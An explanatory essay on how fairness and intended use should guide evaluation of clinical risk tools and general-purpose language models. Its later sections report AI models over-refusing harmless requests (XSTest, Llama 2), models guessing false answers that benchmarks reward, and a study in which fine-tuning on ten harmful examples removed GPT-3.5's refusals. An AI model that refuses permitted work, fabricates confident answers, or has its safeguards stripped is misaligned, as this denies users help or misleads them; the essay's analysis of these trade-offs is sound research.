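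Later evidence somewhat favours the new equation for diagnosis. epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025) summarises a study of 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital. The new equation reclassified 19.2% of the Black patients from normal to abnormal. Their lung function then declined about as fast as that of Black patients whom both equations had classified as abnormal, so many of the new abnormal results were probably correct. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* also reports growing evidence that the new equation predicts breathlessness, quality of life and death at least as well as the old ones.

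Adjusting lung measurements for race was always hard to defend when judging whether someone could do a job. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1974 study of 244 men who had worked with asbestos. The healthy Black men had smaller lung volumes on average than the healthy White men, and this finding helped to establish race adjustment. But the study also found no racial difference in the lung capacity that men needed to reach a given level of exercise. A fire service that wants to know whether someone can climb stairs in heavy equipment does not need the average lung volume for that person's race.

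Employers could also use the adjustment to save money. In the 1990s, Owens Corning argued that Black workers could not join a lawsuit over asbestos because their lungs did not meet race-specific criteria for damage. A Maryland judge rejected the argument in 1999. Most US states use the American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment for workers' compensation. In July 2024, the panel responsible for the guide agreed to recommend the race-neutral equation. A year later, the Department of Veterans Affairs and two workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes.

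Paulus and Kent's distinction supports dropping race for all of these uses. Jobs and payments are polar, so race should not raise or lower anyone's score. Diagnosis is mostly non-polar, but race adds too little accuracy to justify keeping it. Dropping race does not make the existing thresholds right, though. Khazanchi and colleagues argue that there was never good evidence linking the disability thresholds to people's ability to work. They want assessments to give more weight to symptoms and to what a person can do. They also recommend a gradual change, because some workers will lose payments.

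Thresholds for clinical trials also need attention. Many trials for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, accept only people whose lung function results are between 40% and 90% of the expected value. *Spirometry thresholds for clinical trial eligibility* found that switching equations would put over 700 of the 8,182 people in a UK registry above the upper limit, and suggested widening the range to 30–95%. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, call for a review of decisions that rely on thresholds, since every equation has limitations. An organisation that changes only the equation will keep cut-offs that other people chose for results from a different equation.

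### Can a developer choose the flattering measure?

If the relevant fairness measure depends on the use, a developer who has seen the results can describe the use in whatever way makes the results look best. The maker of the tool in the two-group example could call it "a consistent source of information for caseworkers", report that a flag means a 40% risk in both groups, and leave out the false positive rates. Similarly, Narayanan says that companies selling hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but that he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance.

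Developers have much less room to choose a fairness measure that suits their results if they must publish the statement of intended use before anyone tests the tool. The statement would name the action, the threshold, the groups to compare, the fairness measure and the largest difference the developer considers acceptable. If the tool then failed, the developer could not switch to another measure unnoticed. Medical researchers use the same safeguard when they register the main outcome of a trial before treating the first patient. The safeguard works only if the developer has not already run the test in private, so somebody else should hold the test data.

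Publishing the choice of measure early is not enough, because Chouldechova's formula makes some results predictable. Anyone who knew that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had been arrested again could guess that a well-calibrated tool would do better on predictive parity than on false positive rates. The measure therefore has to depend on what the tool is used to decide. A developer who says that a flag can lead to detention should have to report false positive rates, and one who says that it leads to treatment should have to report how many people in each group the tool misses. A dishonest developer could still describe detention as support, but outsiders can check that claim, as ProPublica did when it found that Broward County was using COMPAS mainly to decide who would be released before trial.

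## Should equity be judged by predictions or by what happens to people?

False positive rates and miss rates measure how often a tool makes mistakes, but not how much those mistakes harm people or how much the correct decisions help them. Some researchers therefore give each possible result of a decision a utility, a number for how good or bad that result is for the person. They then compare groups by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

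This comparison can reverse which group is judged worse off. Suppose again that there are two groups, A and B, and that physiotherapists visit everyone who has a 40% risk of a serious fall. As before, a fall is as bad as 40 unnecessary visits, and visits prevent one in four falls.

| | Group A (475 people) | Group B (525 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who will fall whom the tool misses | 63% | 45% |
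| Harm per person without the tool, in unnecessary visits | 2.27 | 4.19 |
| Visits made | 25 | 75 |
| Falls prevented | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Harm per person with the tool, including the visits | 2.12 | 3.76 |

Group A has the higher miss rate, but group B has more falls to begin with, and its members still suffer more harm on average after the visits. The tool reduces harm by about 10% in group B and 7% in group A. Moving visits from B to A would make the miss rates more equal but widen the gap in harm.

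### A calculator for urinary infections

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for UTICalc, a calculator for children aged 2 to 23 months who have a fever. About 7% of children under two who come to an emergency department with a fever have a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't give a urine sample on request, so getting one quickly means putting a catheter, a thin tube, into the bladder. UTICalc estimates the risk of infection from facts such as age, sex and temperature, and recommends a catheter sample if the risk is 2% or more. At that threshold, one missed infection counts as much as 49 unnecessary samples. A second model adds the results of the urine test and recommends antibiotics at a risk of 5%.

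The first version, from 2018, included whether the child was Black, and gave a Black child a lower score than another child with the same symptoms. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) combined 11 studies and found that the odds of urinary infection were 2.4 times as high for other children as for Black children. But race was probably a proxy for other factors, so the researchers replaced it with the child's history of urinary infections and the duration of the fever. The new version was about as accurate as the first.

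Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions on 292 children.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Children recommended for a sample | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Gap in true positive rates between Black and other children | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Average expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Expected utility of other children minus that of Black children | −0.0151 | −0.0068 |

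Removing race made the true positive rates much more equal, a statistically significant change. The changes in average expected utility and in the utility gap between the groups were not statistically significant. The team concluded that the new version made fairer predictions but did not make outcomes fairer.

Although the averages are similar, the new version changed the recommendation for 77 children, more than a quarter of the total. Of the 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a sample and 7 lost one. Of the 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Overall, the new version recommended only seven fewer samples.

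Expected utility can stay almost the same despite so many changes because, for a child near the threshold, the decision makes little difference on average. For a child with a 3% risk, the expected harm of not taking a sample is equivalent to 0.03 × 49, or 1.47, unnecessary samples, while the expected harm of taking one is equivalent to 0.97. Taking the sample therefore reduces expected harm by the equivalent of only half an unnecessary sample.

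The change matters far more to a child who does have an infection. *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race* (Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions at another hospital on 185 children with an infection and 197 without. The version with race missed 12 infections, 10 of them in Black children. The version without race missed six, two of them in Black children. These numbers are small and come from one hospital, but they are counts of actual infections, and they suggest that the more equal true positive rates had some practical value.

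### Where the utilities came from

Anderson and colleagues based their utilities on what an insurer or patient might pay. An emergency visit costs $900 without a catheter sample and $1,300 with one, plus about $24 for the procedure. Antibiotics cost $4. A child whose infection persists comes back for another $900 visit and more antibiotics.

The team then squared the difference between each total and $1,117.50, and rescaled the results so that the worst had a utility of 0 and the best had a utility of 1. They chose $1,117.50 because it made taking a sample and not taking one equally good at a risk of 2%. The study therefore takes UTICalc's threshold as given and can't show whether 2% is right. Applying the published formula to the costs gives these utilities:

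| Result | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No infection, no sample | $900 | 0.996 |
| No infection, sample taken, no antibiotics | $1,324 | 1 |
| Infection, no sample | $1,804 | 0.64 |
| Infection, sample taken, antibiotics work | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Infection, sample taken, antibiotics fail | $2,232 | 0 |

Some of these values are hard to defend. A healthy child is rated slightly better off with a catheter than without one, because $900 is further from $1,117.50 than $1,324 is. An untested child with an infection is rated much better off than one whose antibiotics failed. Both children need a second visit, but care for the child whose antibiotics failed cost more.

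Prices also leave out much of what matters to a family. *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* lists the discomfort of a catheter, the infections it can cause, and the risk that a missed infection will spread to the blood or scar the kidneys. Using hospital prices instead of these harms is a value judgement. With different utilities, the extra samples from Black children might look clearly good or clearly bad.

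The team calculated expected utility from each version's own predicted risks, not from the infections the children actually had. If a child's true risk is 3% but the calculator gives 1.5%, the analysis counts only half the expected harm of not taking the sample. The version with race gave Black children lower risks, which may partly explain why they appear better off than other children under that version. The team repeated the analysis with recalibrated scores and again found almost no change in the average, but this does not rule out errors within each racial group.

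A non-significant difference also does not show that the two versions are equally good. With these utilities, missing an infection instead of finding and treating it lowers a child's utility by about 0.26, so the fall of 0.0005 in the average is equivalent to about two more missed infections per 1,000 children. Given the uncertainty the team reports, the true figure could plausibly be anything from 12 more to eight fewer. Only about 70 in 1,000 such children have an infection. To show that the versions are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then rule out anything larger.

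The result for the gap between groups is even less clear. The gap shrank by 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A change three times its standard deviation would usually be strong evidence of a real difference, but the reported p-value of 0.437 is hard to reconcile with that. The study shows that equality in predictions and equality in outcomes are different measures, but it is weak evidence that removing race made no difference to children.

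### When leaving race out misdirects care

Removing race from a predictive model can also make decisions worse for everyone. In *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues used survey data on about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index. They assumed that screening is worthwhile for people with a risk above 1.5%.

A model without race gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a diabetes risk of 1.15%, but about 2% of such patients have diabetes. It gives a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but the true figure is 1.3%. Doctors using this model would therefore fail to screen the first patient and needlessly screen the second. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have a screening expected to do them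 more harm than good.

Adding race to the model corrects the scores but leaves the error rates unequal. At the 1.5% threshold, the model misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. To make both rates 0.7%, doctors would have to screen White patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. White patients with a 1% risk would then be screened when they would be better off without it, and Asian patients with a 2% risk would miss a screening that would help them. Equalizing the error rates would therefore make both groups worse off, which is hard to justify if the aim is to improve health.

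Members of the same team then estimated the value of the better predictions in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023). They assumed that finding a case of diabetes was worth 70 times the cost of a screening. If a screening costs $100, including race is worth about $7.77 to the average Asian person, about $1.60 to the average White person, and almost nothing to Black and Hispanic people. Most people, including 84% of Asian people, get the same recommendation either way, and most of those whose recommendation changes are near the screening threshold. Coots and colleagues conclude that the health benefits may not justify using race if there are important reasons against it, such as a loss of trust in medicine.

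Including race in predictions brings larger gains when treatment is scarce. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues studied heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. When everyone above the usual risk threshold could have the treatment or screening, including race gained no racial group more than 17 units per 10,000 people, where one unit is the benefit of correctly treating one person with the disease. But if only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, including race would gain Black patients about 80 units per 10,000. The gain is larger because a patient who wrongly misses out under rationing may be far above the level of risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. However, the team assumed that the models with race were accurate, so the versions without race could not do better.

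Two clinical facts replaced race in UTICalc without reducing its accuracy. Coots and colleagues tried something similar for diabetes by adding family history, waist size, income and insurance, but the scores remained wrong for some racial groups. The diabetes results do not show that removing race from UTICalc was a mistake, but they do mean that developers have to test whether other information can replace race in their own tool.

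Even a complete calculation of utilities would not settle the question for someone who thinks it wrong in principle to treat patients differently because of their race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that this view is defensible, but they want its supporters to acknowledge the harm to patients.

People who judge equity by consequences may also care how the benefits are shared. The same team asked 144 Americans how to spend a fixed budget on free rides to court in an imaginary city where Black residents lived further from the courthouse. The most efficient plan gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents and kept 730 people from being jailed for missing court. An equal split kept 710 from being jailed. Only 19% chose the most efficient plan, so most were willing to accept more people being jailed in return for a different distribution of rides.

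### Comparing groups by net benefit

Decision trees like the one for UTICalc need a utility for every possible result. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a simpler measure. Ordinary net benefit can compare two tools for the same group, but not two groups. If nobody gets treatment, net benefit is zero in every group, even though a group with more disease suffers more. They therefore add a term for how common the outcome is:

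subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit,

where π is the share of the group who would have the outcome without treatment and λ is the share of cases that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the outcome, and 0 if everyone has it and nobody gets treatment.

The team used data on 477,558 people in the UK to test a model for referring people at risk of diabetes to a programme of diet and exercise. The referral threshold was 15%, and λ was 0.58, taken from a study of one such programme. Without the programme, the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people. Using a model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, so both groups gained and the gap shrank from 421 to 373. Leaving ethnicity out of the model reduced the net benefit for Asian people by 32 per 10,000 compared with including it.

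Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by making both groups worse off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore recommend trying to raise the benefit for the worst-off group instead of simply narrowing the gap. This need not take anything from other groups if there is enough treatment for everyone who should have it, but if treatment is scarce, somebody must choose who gets it. In a simulation of lung cancer screening with scans for only 3% of people, the choice of thresholds could change the benefit for the most deprived fifth of the population by 4.2 per 10,000, but changed the overall benefit by no more than 0.8. Many people would accept such a small overall loss to help the most deprived, but that is a value judgement that does not follow from the formula.

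Anderson and colleagues rightly object that net benefit only adds up true and false positives, so it cannot represent preferences such as a strong aversion to rare disasters. But a more detailed tree needs more numbers, and the UTICalc study shows how easily strange values can go unnoticed. With subgroup net benefit, a critic has to check only the threshold and λ. The λ in the diabetes example deserves checking because the team used the same value for every ethnic group, and the programme may not work equally well for all of them.

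Few measures of fairness account for clinical benefit. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 measures in 42 studies. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical utility. The main search used the word "fairness" and ended in October 2024, so it could have missed research that compares health outcomes between groups under another name. The findings still suggest that a developer who picks a measure from this literature will probably pick one that leaves out what treatment does for patients.

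### Is the tool the right thing to study?

These studies of expected utility or net benefit calculated what would happen if staff acted on every recommendation. None followed patients to see what happened after doctors used the tool. Narayanan considers this kind of gap fundamental. In his view, a tool's statistics have at best a weak connection to justice, and asking whether an algorithm is fair is "effectively a category error". He argues that researchers should instead study the whole institution, including its goals, its rules and the staff who apply them.

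His best example is the introduction of risk scores for bail decisions in Kentucky, which benefited White defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient after the change than judges in racially mixed cities, while within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Nobody could have discovered the unequal benefit from the tool's error rates, or from utilities that assumed all judges would respond alike.

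Other harms do not show up in any comparison of scores. Narayanan points out that employers mostly use automated video interviews and personality games for low-paid jobs such as call-centre work. Even if these tools treat every race and sex equally, they impose a demeaning process mainly on poorer applicants. When governments wrongly accuse people of welfare fraud, the worst failure may be that the accused have no way to appeal.

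But "category error" is too strong. Researchers used statistics to uncover the injustice of the tool that predicted healthcare costs, and changing what the tool predicted removed most of that injustice. Narayanan accepts that there are a few such cases, including a CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women.

A statement of a tool's intended use and the harm its errors cause can reveal more than the tool's statistics, because it also describes the institution's decision. Suppose a court publishes that it detains anyone with a risk of re-arrest above 30%. That threshold implies that one missed re-arrest is as bad as about 2.3 unnecessary detentions, and the public can ask whether that is right. In a study that Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths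 of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify people with such a risk. This is an objection to detaining anyone because of a prediction, and it depends on comparing the harm of unnecessary detention with the harm of the crimes that detention would prevent.

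Narayanan also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and find out what they value by choosing between specific policies. His argument is an objection to asking hospital staff whether they value safety more than comfort. It applies much less to asking them how many unnecessary catheter samples are as bad as one missed infection, because that question is about a specific policy. The staff might still need to see which children each threshold would flag before they could answer.

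A statement written in advance cannot establish how staff will respond to a tool, whether appeals will work, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should treat the introduction of a tool as a change of policy and measure its effects on decisions and outcomes. One of their examples is a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Another is a study of Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on their success. Both systems aimed to help struggling students, and a full statement of use for each would have looked much the same.

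## Can a general-purpose AI model have an intended use?

The statement of use for the falls tool could name the nurses, the patients and the visit, but a company that trains a large language model has no such list. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learns from huge collections of text to reply to almost anything a person types. The same model may suggest names for a cat and then tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug.

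A company trains a general-purpose model before knowing who will use it or what they will ask. Training still affects how readily the model answers when it is likely to be wrong, and which requests it refuses. Both tendencies make some kinds of error less likely and others more likely, and the people harmed by those errors may weigh them quite differently.

### When should a model say "I don't know"?

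Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Whether a model should risk an answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

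p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence p, the chance that its answer is correct, is above t. The threshold is 90% if a mistake loses nine points and 50% if it loses one. The penalty is the same factor that net benefit applies to false positives.

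Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers, so t is zero and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses gets a higher score than the one that admits when it is unsure. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its grading scale might still rank such a reply below an answer containing falsehoods. Developers compete for high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

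The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues trace some of the guessing to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. For example, no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but tests without a penalty for wrong answers discourage this.

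Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in each question. The instructions would be to answer only if the model's confidence is above, say, 90%, because a mistake loses nine points. Some university entrance exams in India have similar rules, and candidates know them in advance. Kalai and colleagues want this change made to the tests that developers already compete on, because good results on those tests can easily outweigh a poor result on a separate test for hallucinations.

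"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that the penalty for a mistake would ideally match the harm it does in real life, but considers this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. The paper would accept penalties that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. That is reasonable for a test, because varying the penalty shows whether a model can follow whatever confidence threshold its users choose, though not which threshold they should choose.

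### Which models guess, and who should use them?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests how often models guess on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and reports the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In late October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), this "hallucination rate" was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

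These percentages are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its replies. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, even though it gives twice as many wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate of the models above, but only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

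The firm also publishes a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%. Its figures are enough to estimate how three of the models would score with other penalties.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score if a mistake costs 1 point | Score if a mistake costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | about 30 |
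| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 58 | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | about −90 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best choice if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 0.6 points, Argon is best if it is more than about four, and Carbon is best in between. The calculation applies different penalties to the same answers, so it describes the models' default behaviour. A model told that the penalty was nine points might decline to answer more often.

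A pharmacist looking up a maximum dose needs a model like Argon, because a wrong figure could poison someone, while "I don't know" only means spending a minute with a reference book. A programmer whose software automatically tests each suggestion is barely harmed by a wrong one and would prefer a model that keeps trying. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes a similar distinction. It accepts attempts that may fail in coding but says that "factual information should never be made up". Taken literally, "never" would mean a threshold of 100%, at which a model could answer almost nothing.

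The distinction between factual questions and other tasks also doesn't quite match the distinction between when a model should and shouldn't guess. Someone solving a crossword is asking for facts, but can usually spot a wrong answer because it doesn't fit the squares. GPT-6.2 Astra's readiness to guess suits people who can easily check an answer. A doctor might want ten possible explanations for a strange set of symptoms, knowing that nine must be wrong, and then ask for a dose, where even one wrong answer is unacceptable. The best threshold for answering is very different for these two requests, even though the doctor is using the same model in the same product.

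A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The definition of the rate also matters. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day. That month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the same model a rate of 51%. The two companies were almost certainly measuring different things, so both figures may be correct. A hospital that saw only the 2% figure would learn very little about how the model responds when a nurse asks a question it can't answer.

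### Refusing the harmless and helping the harmful

Refusals involve the same kind of trade-off, because a model can err by refusing a harmless request or by helping with a harmful one. If helping with a harmful request is K times as bad as refusing a harmless one, then by the earlier threshold formula the model should refuse when the chance that a request is harmful is above 1/(1 + K).

Nearly everyone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed wants to avoid mixing them, and the warning is on the bottle, so an answer would tell a poisoner little that they couldn't already find out. If helping a poisoner in this small way were 99 times as bad as refusing an anxious parent, the model should answer unless more than one in 100 people who ask meant harm. If giving the wrong person instructions for growing a deadly virus were a million times as bad as refusing a scientist,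 the model should refuse even if only one in 100,000 meant harm.

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that describes how its Claude models should behave, takes a similar approach. The model is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best reply for the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage. The constitution also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside rather than a safe default. However, the one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-million figures are only illustrations, and the document does not give a ratio for ordinary requests about medicines, locks or computer security.

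OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), told models in its February 2025 version to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-level rules conflicted. This rule treats an unnecessary refusal as the lesser error in those conflicts, whatever the request. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

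Two people could accept all five values and still disagree about whether to answer a question on picking locks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a line-by-line comparison with the previous version, criticises many of the new examples for having answers so obvious that they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The answer in a difficult case depends on how serious each of the two errors is relative to the other, so difficult examples would reveal more about OpenAI's judgement than the list of values does.

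The five values also include honesty about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. Less than three weeks after the update, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra. This does not prove that OpenAI failed to follow its own document, because the rate does not show whether the wrong answers came with a warning. But a reader of the document could not have predicted whether the next model would guess on 5% or 59% of the questions it could not answer.

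Researchers can measure both refusal errors with pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one harmful. Paul Röttger and colleagues did this in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. That model is out of date, but the result shows that a developer trying to prevent harmful answers can produce a model that refuses many harmless requests.

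Knowing both error rates is not enough to choose a model. Suppose model A refuses 1% of harmless requests and helps with 5% of harmful ones, while model B refuses 5% and helps with 1%. The table shows what happens with a million requests on two services.

| | Model A | Model B | B is better if helping with a harmful request is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, 1 request in 1,000 harmful | 9,990 needless refusals, 50 harmful replies | 49,950 needless refusals, 10 harmful replies | 999 needless refusals |
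| Service that attracts abuse, 1 in 10 harmful | 9,000 needless refusals, 5,000 harmful replies | 45,000 needless refusals, 1,000 harmful replies | 9 needless refusals |

A company that thinks a harmful reply is as bad as 100 needless refusals should use A for the public chatbot and B for the other service. In practice, a model can also leave out the dangerous part of an answer or ask what the information is for. In 2025 OpenAI began training models to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, instead of only choosing between full help and refusal. Partial answers make both errors less serious, but someone still has to judge how much detail is too much.

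### Who could write the statement?

The makers of general-purpose models usually limit their use with a usage policy, a list of things customers must not do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. Such a policy rules out some dangerous uses and gives the company grounds to close an account, but it does not state how well the model performs in the uses that remain. The requirement for human review is also vague, and the judge who cited COMPAS scores when sentencing Eric Loomis would have met it.

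A company that builds a product on a general model can state its intended use in much more detail. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant to tell its pharmacists the maximum dose of a drug, and decides that a wrong dose is at least as bad as 19 unnecessary trips to the reference book. Its threshold is therefore 95%, and it does not have to decide how the model should behave in unrelated uses, such as answering questions about crosswords. The chain can write this threshold into the instructions the model receives with every question, then test the assistant on 1,000 real questions from its shops. If 10% of the doses it gives are wrong, the instruction has not worked, and the chain needs another model.

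OpenAI has moved slightly in this direction. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, describes healthcare versions of Astra and Sol from November 2026 that search a special index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Citations make wrong answers easier to detect, which changes the risk of guessing. But "healthcare" covers both a doctor who wants ten possible diagnoses and a pharmacist who wants one correct dose, so whoever builds the final product still has to state its use.

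This solution has two gaps. First, the product's builder did not train the model and may not be able to correct its behaviour with instructions. Second, many people type their questions straight into a general chatbot, where only the company that made the model could write a statement of intended use.

European law divides the work in a similar way. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in a separate category, defined by their ability to perform many distinct tasks and to fit into many different products. Since August 2025, their makers have had to document the tasks they intend a model to perform, the policy on acceptable use, and what they designed it to optimise. They must also help the companies that build on the model to understand its abilities and limits. These requirements imply that a general-purpose model has intended tasks, but the Act does not specify how detailed the description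 must be. "Answering questions" would cover both the crossword question and the dose question.

The duty to explain what the model optimises could be more informative. A full answer would state whether the makers penalised wrong answers during training, and by how much. The Act does not specifically require that number, and the documentation is for regulators and companies that use the model, not for the public. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for risks to society as a whole.

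Companies that adapt a model can acquire some of these duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is a poor measure of how much the model's treatment of errors has changed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to break down its refusals. A company could therefore reverse the original maker's decision about which error is worse while staying far below the computing threshold.

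The Act's rule about new purposes, which applied to the council's home-visit program, instead depends on how a system is used. It would also apply to a company that has a chatbot rank job applicants. This suits the problem better, because the company knows who the applicants are and what happens to those ranked low. But the rule does not cover the many uses that can hurt someone and are not on the high-risk list.

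### What can anyone assess in the model itself?

The results above support assessing a general-purpose model only for particular uses. The model that answers questions best changes with the penalty, and the one that refuses best changes with the share of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis, which publishes general rankings, also advises people to choose models according to "the demands of the use case" when knowledge matters. Enni and Assent considered "detecting objects in images" too vague to guide a design, and "assisting people" is vaguer still. On this view, whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses too much depends on its use, just as whether a 10% threshold is too low depends on what the threshold is for.

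However, some properties are valuable for every use, such as what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A model has this property if it answers when its confidence is above whatever threshold the instructions state, and otherwise declines. An evaluator can test this by asking the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and counting the right and wrong answers each time. The test does not require anyone to decide how bad a mistake is. Like the calibration test for QRISK3, it checks whether users can safely apply their own values to the tool's output.

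The maker is also best placed to fix a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later stage that makes a model useful as an assistant. A pharmacy chain can choose the threshold in its instructions, but it can't easily restore calibration lost during the maker's training.

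Behavioural calibration also has limits. It counts every wrong answer equally, although a dose that is ten times too high is a much more serious mistake than one that is 5% too high. A biography with 30 correct statements and one false one is also hard to classify as right or wrong. Evaluators would still need tests for particular uses to find out how serious the remaining errors are.

A few refusals can also be judged without knowing the use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model itself, rather than any one product, could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, or carry out cyberattacks. If a request could help someone build a weapon that could kill thousands, almost any plausible weighting of harmful answers against needless refusals leads to refusal, so people with different values can agree on the default.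 Cyberattacks are harder, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The report lists "trusted access" among Google's safeguards. Checking who the users are can lower the share of harmful requests, which allows a model to refuse less often under the same weighting.

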